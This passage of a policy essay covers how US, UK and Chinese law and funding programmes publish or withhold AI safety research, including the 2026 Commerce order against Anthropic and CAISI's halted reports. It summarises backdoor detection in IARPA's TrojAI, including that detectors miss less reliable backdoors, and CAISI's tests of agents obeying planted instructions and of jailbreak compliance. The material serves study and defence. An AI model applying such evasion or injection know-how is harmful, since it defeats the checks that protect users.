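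An unpublished safety method at a company falls outside both exclusions, but exporting it does not necessarily require a licence. The Commerce Department requires licences mainly for items on its control list, which generally does not include methods for training or inspecting AI models. Technology not on the list can go to most countries without a licence. Export controls therefore do little to restrict most safety knowledge, though the department could add such methods to the list.

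### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, U.S. officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open university research. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the leakage, and in 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive covers fundamental research that the federal government funds at universities and laboratories. If national security requires control of such research, the agency must classify it. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work, except where a statute provides for it.

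Under the directive, an agency cannot call a university project open and then informally ask the researchers to leave out key results. Agencies can get around this in two ways. They can write restrictions into the award from the start, so that the project no longer counts as fundamental research. This is how controlled unclassified information coexists with the directive. They can also rely on the directive's exception for statutes, which covers export control law.

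No president has publicly withdrawn Directive 189. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it in 2001, and the Defense Department instructed its offices to follow it in 2010. But it is a statement of presidential policy, so a president could end it with a signature. The fundamental-research exclusion in the export regulations and the exception in the defence contract clause would remain in force, because agencies would have to amend those separately.

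### Restriction by place, and silence

Some research is withheld because of where it is done. The US Department of Energy owns national laboratories, mostly run by contractors, whose secure areas hold classified data and computers. Anyone who works in those areas needs a clearance, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can get one. Foreign scientists can work in the open parts of many laboratories after a check, but a law passed in 2024 generally bars citizens of China, Russia and some other countries from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

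A finding from a restricted research site may itself be unclassified. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment if it used a classified model or secret test data, and they have limited access to the people who could explain it. Restricting access to a site also affects researchers more than documents, because it determines who learns the unwritten parts of a method.

The simplest way to withhold research is not to publish it, which requires no legal authority and leaves no public record. An agency may lack the time to write a report or fear embarrassment, and a company may want to keep an advantage. Americans can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and it usually does not cover results that only a contractor or grantee holds. Unlike an official who classifies research, someone who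 leaves it unpublished does not have to give a reason or set a date for its release, so outsiders cannot appeal the decision.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received his letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

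In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said Commerce acted because another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, and that it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary, classified testing of new models, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce acted before that process could begin.

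Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never one so broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Japanese and Russians.

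The theory also depended on two new claims, that a model is controlled technology and that answering a prompt counts as releasing it. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, would have controlled a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. But a user who types a question never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

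Commerce's best reply would be that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access might then be as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. The essay also mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's narrower theory that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would cover a model's instructions for building a weapon, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole.

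Under the existing rules, the objections look stronger than the theory. They did not help users that evening, because Anthropic complied at once. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the return of global access to Fable 5 the next day. In exchange, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

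The order withheld two products and no research, and everything Anthropic had published about its safety methods stayed public. But safety research on a frontier model requires access to the model. The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and under the order its foreign staff would have needed a licence to continue, as would a safety researcher at Anthropic on a work visa. If Commerce's theory became settled law, any foreign academic who studies an American model through its public interface could need the US government's permission.

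### China's draft export list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that nobody may export and a longer one of technologies whose export requires a licence, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) describes. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Since the day of publication, exporters have also had to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad. Registration lets the ministry see who is sending what to whom, but it is not a licence.

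According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft would require a licence for any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranked among the world's top ten on leading public tests when exported. It would also require licences for advanced agents, AI chip designs and the technology of very large computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright bans include models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

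The Chinese draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it also does not cover the use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. On that point, the draft is more permissive than Lutnick's June order.

The publicly reported items do not include alignment, interpretability or safety evaluation as such. A Chinese university could therefore still share a published safety method freely, and an unpublished one would probably not fall under the list unless it formed part of a listed model or agent. Research on cyber safety is more likely to be covered. According to the ministry's explanation, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the list bans exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious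 code, and restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Researchers who test whether a model can attack a network, as the British institute does, may need to build tools that both generate malicious code and find vulnerabilities. A Chinese laboratory could have trouble sending such a test to a foreign partner, even though its purpose is defensive.

The exemption covers only what is already public, not the first release of something new. Automatic licences would be given for open-source releases of listed technology and for exports for joint research that uses foreign resources or for work on international standards. The ministry promises to approve these almost immediately. One Chinese developer, MiniMax, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models. It is less clear how the rules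 would apply to a new academic paper. The exports that require registration are mainly transfers of ownership, licences to use a technology and changes of control, and publishing a paper is none of these. However, the ministry can add other cases by notice, so a cautious author might ask it before publishing.

### Four cases

Suppose a university team writes a paper on inspecting the inside of neural networks, with a grant from the US Defense Department. If the team intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions, the work is fundamental research. Under Directive 189, the department must either classify it or leave it unrestricted. To classify it, an official would have to show that the government has enough control over the results and describe the damage that releasing them could cause. Foreign students can take part without export licences. They may need licences if the funding contract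 requires approval before publication. They may also need them if the army supplies a controlled system for the team to inspect, because the exclusion for fundamental research covers its results but not the controlled material used to produce them.

An official could easily justify classifying a list of failures in a targeting system that soldiers already use. The list concerns both a weapon and a system's vulnerabilities, and an enemy who knew what confused the system could arrange to confuse it. The official would probably mark the list Secret. If nobody did, the Defense Department could still treat it as controlled unclassified information and limit it with a distribution statement, and the State Department's weapons rules would restrict its export. Directive 189 would not exempt the list from these restrictions, since testing a fielded product is not fundamental research. However, the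 restrictions apply to facts about that particular system. If researchers later used public images and a public model to show that such systems become overconfident in fog, an official would need a separate reason to classify their result.

The legal ways to withhold a set of test questions on biological weapons depend largely on who wrote them. Bucknall and colleagues identify tests of chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities as an area of AI safety that involves sensitive security information. If government scientists wrote the questions, an official can classify them under the category for weapons of mass destruction. If a company wrote them with its own money and knowledge, the government does not own them, and biology has no equivalent of the born-secret rule. Export control might apply to answers that explain how to produce a listed pathogen, unless the information is already public.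 The company would probably keep the questions private anyway, because they could help an attacker and would lose their value as a test once public, but it could still publish the scores.

The hardest case is a training method that a mixed team of Americans and foreigners develops at a national laboratory. If the team works in the open part of the site and plans to publish, the method is fundamental research and the foreign members need no licence. But the government controls the laboratory's results, so an official could later classify the method as a technological matter relating to national security. The foreign members could not normally obtain clearances. They would lose access to their own notes while still knowing most of what was in them, and the laboratory would have to continue without some of the people who understood the method best. The laboratory could also leave the method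 unclassified but decide not to publish it. The fundamental research exclusion would then no longer apply, and if Commerce had placed such methods on its control list, the American members would need a licence to keep discussing it with their foreign colleagues.

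## How often defence-funded safety research is published

The US government can legally withhold most of the safety research it buys for military or intelligence purposes, but in most of the programmes on the public record it has paid for papers, code and data that anyone can use. The clearest exception is a programme for attacking AI systems that the armed forces may soon use in battle.

### DARPA programmes that published

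DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid for models that could explain their outputs in terms people could understand. Eleven teams, most led by universities, built such systems, and a twelfth studied what makes an explanation useful. The teams published papers throughout the programme and collected some of their software in a public toolkit.

The Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018, funded research on how engineers can show that a vehicle or aircraft is safe when part of its control system has learned from data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released VerifAI, which searches simulations for situations in which such a system fails. A Vanderbilt team released a tool that calculates which outputs a neural network can produce from a given range of inputs. Boeing, a defence contractor, let the Berkeley researchers test an experimental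 network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The network was not in service, and in 2020 the two groups jointly published the failures they found.

GARD, the one defence programme in the funding tally, dealt with inputs altered to deceive a model. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks as needing less and less knowledge of the target while beating stronger defences. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, offered grants and cooperative agreements as well as contracts, which made it easier for universities to take part. In December 2021 DARPA released the programme's testbed, datasets and tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). The testbed, Armory, runs repeatable trials of defences against a library of known attacks, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). DARPA also pointed researchers to a public set of images of physical patches that fool AI systems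 in real scenes.

MeriTalk quotes the programme's manager as explaining this openness by saying that cryptographers had found their technology improved when they let outsiders attack it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's chief AI office in March 2024. By then foreign researchers had been free to use the public tools for more than two years, and this had not stopped the military from adopting the results.

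DARPA took a larger risk with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The contest was closer to cyber defence than to AI safety, and the tools are dual use because attackers also want to find flaws. Even so, when the contest ended in August 2025, DARPA announced that all seven finalists would make their systems open source, and four did so at once.

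### An intelligence agency that published its failures

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, might seem less likely to publish. Its TrojAI programme looked for backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours somebody has trained into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain patch in an image or phrase in a text. An analyst who downloads a model from the internet can't easily tell whether it has a backdoor.

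*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes how the programme worked. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. Companies and research institutes worked with universities to build the detectors. The government's testers trained large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and gave the teams examples to learn from. The testers then ran each team's detector on unseen models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The US government publishes only total figures for intelligence spending, with no separate figure for TrojAI.

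The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is quick but becomes less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that would cause it. It takes far more computing but did better on large models. Neither method solved the problem for large language models, where the number of possible triggers is enormous.

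The final report lists 127 publications. Some concern general statistics or machine learning, so the figure overstates the work on backdoors, but others describe new and stealthier attacks. The government even released models that the testers had built but not used, and the public data catalogue lists them under *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

IARPA also published what its detectors miss. In one experiment, testers ran the four best detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors did not fire reliably enough for the official test. All four had scored perfectly on the official models, but their results on these 12 varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker could learn from this to plant less reliable backdoors, but a hospital or a foreign government also needs this information before it trusts a scan that finds no backdoor.

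Some of the benefit extended well beyond espionage. The testers found that ordinary models develop "natural" trojans when they learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of the detection methods can help find these flaws too. Reese and colleagues got less engagement from outside researchers than they had hoped for, although people around the world used the datasets. The programme's manager was more upbeat in AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, saying that the programme was already affecting related science before it ended.

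### A programme that needs clearances

DARPA's SABER programme sends a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), calls for unclassified, controlled unclassified and Secret work. Only American organisations able to store Secret material can lead a team, and each needs at least three senior managers who are US citizens with clearances. The guide to which facts are classified is itself controlled, and DARPA sends it only to eligible organisations that ask.

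In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a university asked whether it could do fundamental research within the programme, free of publication limits. DARPA answered that SABER is not fundamental research, so DARPA must review and approve any paper before submission. Contractors can do much of the work between exercises without classified material, but they need DARPA's permission to publish that work too.

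DARPA did publish the formula for scoring the red team:

ARTE = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that depend on the mission. If each weight is one-third and T and C are both 0.5, an attack that halves the target's performance scores 2. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% over nine months, to 2.8 in this example. If the attack became no faster or cheaper, it would have to cut performance to about 7% of normal.

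Anyone can learn from the formula how to compare attacks, but an enemy who had the scores for a particular vehicle could see which attacks are worth the money. DARPA also told bidders that it wanted ways to find vulnerabilities rather than defend against them, and that they could propose methods for attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones. SABER is safety research in that it discovers how AI systems fail, but it also builds weapons.

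### What followed the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the DARPA programme that became AI Forge. In its research agenda, DARPA set out 15 challenges and promised to revise them every six months. It cleared the document for unlimited public release, although the challenges in effect list weaknesses in military AI.

AI Forge's rules favour openness more strongly than those of any earlier programme in this group. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, projects are classed as fundamental research and should use permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone anywhere reuse the code. National laboratories cannot take part. In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million. According to GovSignals, the second round added a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research on their own, which matters to every developer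 that automates its research.

Although the results are open, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval before the team can pitch its idea. DARPA also seems to want to keep the option of less open research. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), it asked each university whether it could handle controlled or classified research and which contract terms, including publication restrictions, tend to delay a signature.

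By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, but the forum listed no active projects and no published outcomes. So far, AI Forge is evidence only of what DARPA intends. CLARA, a DARPA programme on high-assurance AI, is at a similarly early stage, with proposals due in April 2026. DARPA expected the proposals to be unclassified, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

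### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a security remit and publishes regularly. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and what AISI's *Our Research Agenda* calls the national security community. The agenda states that the work is too sensitive for the institute to publish all its methods and objectives. It describes research on cyberattacks, crime, autonomous systems and manipulation in some detail, but omits the details of "dual-use science", the institute's term for AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks and for the misuse that could follow.

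AISI shares its tools more openly than its other work. It says that governments, companies and universities around the world use Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and ControlArena, its software for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. In June 2026 AISI also began to release parts of the internal software it uses for its own tests.

The institute took longer to publish results. In May 2024 it released partial findings on five models, using colours in place of their names (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). Raconteur later counted two detailed public evaluations and 22 models that the institute had tested but kept anonymous. The institute released its first public analysis of trends in December 2025, after two years of testing models (AISI, 2025). By 2026 it was naming models within weeks of testing them, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview's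 simulated network attack. CAISI, by contrast, stopped publishing its reports that year.

Foreign developers can therefore get the institute's testing software and many of its conclusions. They are least likely to get its tests for biological and chemical misuse. The institute shares findings with British and American officials, security partners, other institutes and the companies concerned, so a developer outside those groups may learn of a weakness late or without the details.

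### State-backed research in China

Chinese laboratories that depend on the state also publish a good deal of safety research. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government backs, and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory then published tests of named Chinese and American models for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. A Peking University group has released code and a large dataset for training models to be helpful without being harmful.

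These are civilian bodies, so the NSF or the British institute is a better comparison than DARPA. Some Chinese military research is published too. Scientists from the Academy of Military Science co-wrote a 2022 conference paper on painted patterns that stop AI systems from recognising a car. The work used simulated cars and publicly known detection models. A study of how to hide a particular Chinese tank from a particular American drone would be much more useful to an army, and is unlikely to appear at a conference.

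### What predicts openness

| Programme | Stage | Who did the work | What they studied | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Basic and applied | Mostly universities | General methods | Papers and code |
| Assured Autonomy | Applied | Universities and contractors | General methods, experimental vehicles and aircraft | Papers and code |
| GARD | Applied | Universities and companies | General attacks and defences | Papers, code and data |
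| TrojAI | Applied | Universities, companies and government laboratories | Models built for the programme | Papers, data and a full report |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Applied | Company and university teams | Flaws in widely used software | Finalists' code |
| SABER | Close to fielded | Cleared contractors and government laboratories | Particular military vehicles and drones | Papers only with DARPA's approval |
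| AI Forge | Basic | Universities | General methods with military uses | Nothing yet; open licences planned |

In these seven programmes, early-stage research, university teams and general methods mostly go together, so it is hard to tell which most affects publication. A few cases suggest that the subject of the research matters more than who employs the researchers. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, helped to test TrojAI's detectors, and the Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds, contributed some of the analysis. IARPA published their work with the rest. SABER, by contrast, applies its publication rule to universities as well as contractors.

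Research on named systems is sometimes published. Boeing's taxiing network appeared in an academic paper, and the British institute now publishes results on named commercial models. Secrecy becomes likely when soldiers will use the system and an enemy could exploit its particular weaknesses. Secrecy also depends on how dangerous the subject is. The British institute withholds more about dual-use science than about manipulation, although it studies both on similar models.

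The employer still indirectly affects whether research is published. University scientists need publications for their careers, and many of their students are foreign. An agency that wants the best academic teams has to offer terms they can accept, as DARPA did with GARD and is doing with AI Forge. If the expertise moved to cleared contractors or to companies that already keep their methods private, the agency would have less reason to offer open terms.

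The visible American programmes therefore suggest that agencies publish general methods and withhold the weaknesses of particular military systems. The premise that states tend to withhold safety research funded for security reasons is too broad to describe these programmes. This pattern helps other countries, because a company in Seoul can use a better way to detect backdoors but has little use for the failure rate of an American drone.

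### The programmes nobody can count

Secret programmes do not advertise for bids or publish final reports, so any publication rate calculated from public sources is too high, and nobody outside government knows by how much.

Of the six programmes in the table that have gone beyond planning, five (83%) published freely. If there were one hidden programme for every visible one, and none of the hidden ones published, the rate would fall to five in 12, or 42%. With three hidden programmes for every visible one, it would be five in 24, or 21%. Counting programmes also ignores their size, and a single secret programme could cost more than all the visible ones together.

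The visible programmes are not a representative sample even of unclassified work. GARD and TrojAI are well known because their tools and data circulated widely. An unclassified project whose contractor wrote a report only for the Defense Department would not get that attention, and might be recorded only in a contract database.

SABER shows how the gap arises. The public knows about the programme because DARPA needed outside companies to build attack tools and had to issue a public call telling them how to apply. DARPA did not use that call to recruit the government team that carries out the attacks, and this team may draw on national laboratories and other government research centres. If DARPA had already had suitable contractors with clearances, it might never have issued the call.

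Open programmes also leave some findings unpublished. IARPA published methods for finding backdoors, but intelligence agencies do not announce which of their own models they have scanned or what they found. Other users could use those results to decide which suppliers to distrust. The Chinese military's record is even harder to assess because it publishes less about its budgets and contracts than the Pentagon does.

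This problem affects the comparison between kinds of research less than it affects the overall rate. Secret programmes probably include many more studies of fielded systems, which fits the pattern. They would undermine the pattern only if they also included a large amount of work on general methods, such as new training techniques. The published record cannot rule that out. Until recently there was reason to doubt it, because most people able to do such research worked at universities and companies and published freely. Companies now publish less about their strongest models, so this reason is weaker than it was when GARD began.

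### Forecasts of a secret state project

Some people expect the state to take over frontier AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. He expected the leading companies to join it and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

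He argued first that the companies could not protect their models and key research ideas from Chinese espionage, and that only a government could provide good enough security. He also expected secrecy to help with alignment, because a country with a two-year lead could spend months making its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would feel forced to press on. Alignment research on the strongest models requires access to them, so in such a project much of that research would take place under the same secrecy.

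In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all kinds of mental work. To win a race with China, the commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It did not say what would happen to safety research.

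Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They wrote that a project of that size would be impossible to hide, and that a rival that expected to lose the race might sabotage the data centres or escalate the conflict. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to allow more time for alignment, but it could instead provoke an attack that reduced that time.

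There are also practical objections. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money, a fraction of what private investors now put into American AI each year. Staffing would also be difficult. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a project that required clearances would lose many of the others, including people who work on alignment.

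As of December 2026 there is no such project, and private companies still train the leading American models. Aschenbrenner's date has not yet passed. The closest official counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It links the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up scientific research with AI, but it does not bring the companies' own research under state control.

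So far, mostly AI models, rather than research on them, have moved into classified settings. In 2025 OpenAI supplied reasoning models for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that now runs on a classified network and also serves scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Anthropic has built versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified information. A company that supplies a model to a secure laboratory can still study the versions it keeps outside and publish its findings. But if a physicist at Los Alamos finds that a model makes dangerous errors in weapons calculations, the details will probably stay classified, even if the same fault affects civilian engineering.

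Some safety research has also moved into classified settings. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, tested in a Top Secret setting whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. That work later contributed to a filter for nuclear risks. The testing had to be secret because the testers needed classified knowledge to tell which answers were correct. Most alignment research needs no such knowledge, and the companies have continued to do theirs outside classified settings.

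The good publication record of GARD and TrojAI would be weak evidence of how much Aschenbrenner's project would publish if it came about. Those programmes studied general methods and relied on people who wanted to publish. Alignment researchers in a state project would have clearances and would be studying one particular system that the government was about to use, so their position would be much closer to that of SABER's contractors.

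## The 2026 shift to classified AI testing in the United States

During 2026, even without a secret state project, the US government closed to the public its safety testing of what new models can do, which had been partly public. The change began at CAISI, a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, and by December it had reached research inside AI companies.

### CAISI's tests before June

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for industry. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public about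 the tests.

The government therefore decided whether to publish test results, and for a while it published them. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint reports on their pre-launch tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, were probably more useful to people in other countries. In September 2025 the centre compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. In one test, it planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read to complete a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.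 CAISI published a report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on 1 May 2026.

These reports served an American interest because they gave buyers a reason to avoid a Chinese competitor, but they were also useful to the buyers. A company in Jakarta that had built a customer-service agent on DeepSeek could learn for free that a stranger might hijack the agent with a carefully worded email. The company did have to bear in mind who had done the testing.

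### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Its stated policy is to harden American computer systems, protect American technology from theft by adversaries and develop the country's AI capabilities.

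The third section of the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, decides which models receive that designation after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department.

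The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define the phrase or make clear who applies it. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which most naturally means the decision about the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took it to cover the sharing as well in a letter sent to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Either way, a developer in Toronto without a clearance would depend on somebody writing an unclassified version.

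The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer could also help choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The section expressly states that none of this creates a licensing or permit requirement.

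There is a reasonable case for keeping much of the benchmarking secret. Published test questions soon lose their value, and criminals could use a full table of scores to see which model was most worth stealing or jailbreaking. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and distribute the patches, and it directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled defences. A patch for widely used software protects users abroad too, even if they never see the test that exposed the flaw.

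The Congressional Research Service raised mostly practical concerns, including that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that government systems full of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. It also saw a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, in the sense of giving models human values, towards security against outside threats.

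Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies. The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These requirements are close to the goals of AI safety research, so they give the agencies a continuing reason to fund it. The memorandum also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing and research. The Congressional Research Service's description mentions no rule on whether the results should be public. Companies that do joint research with the NSA will probably publish little of it, though this is a guess based on the agency involved.

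### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. Budd's letter cites that article and says the White House directed CAISI to stop publishing findings from the testing and evaluation of frontier models.

The newspaper's headline linked the move to growing national-security concerns, and the administration has said little more in public. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had suddenly stopped. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre in the autumn, the White House replied with a general statement about American leadership in AI.

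The executive order signed a week earlier is the best guide to the reasoning. If the NSA is to keep its assessments of a model's hacking skills classified, a second agency publishing scores for the same model would undermine that secrecy. CAISI's testers may also have been finding more dangerous information. A report describing the cyberattacks a model carried out successfully could help attackers, unlike a report that it failed at most of them.

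This reasoning works for cyber tests but does not explain why the other reports had to stop. The classified process covers cyber capabilities, but the instruction, as Budd describes it, covers frontier model testing in general. The United States seems to gain little by keeping quiet about a Chinese model that obeys instructions planted in an email, because anyone who wants to exploit that weakness can download the model and look for it.

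Without attacking the executive order, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it. He argued that open findings help American researchers and the firms that design tests, and that reports like those on DeepSeek steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not appeal to the interests of other countries, but foreign developers could have read the reports he wanted, so his request is an example of a purely national interest favouring publication.

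Nobody had to classify the reports to stop them, so the rules on release dates and appeals did not apply.

Some related work continued in public. In July, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test that helps government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). So the centre's partners could still release a test, even in a sensitive field, while the centre's own findings about particular models stayed private.

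None of the government's known actions in 2026 classified a training technique or a way of inspecting a model. CAISI stopped publishing what it learned about dangerous capabilities, but in the same year it helped to launch DARPA's AI Forge, an open programme on safety methods in which it is a partner.

The halt complicates the pattern in DARPA's and IARPA's programmes, which mostly published general methods and withheld the weaknesses of particular military systems. CAISI is a civilian body that tests commercial models. Evidently, knowledge about a particular system can become a security matter even when the system is sold to the public, if it is capable enough.

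Britain chose to publish similar information. Its AI Security Institute announced that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the simulated network attack, so it evidently did not think the score had to be secret. Its reports also replace some of what CAISI no longer publishes, because the institute tests American models and readers in any country can see the results. This depends on American companies continuing to give the institute access, which the June export-control order against Anthropic briefly put in doubt.

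### The unreleased framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. *As AI models break free* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were criticising its strategy as "ad-hoc". The text was still unavailable on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

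Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. In its complaint, the group called the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

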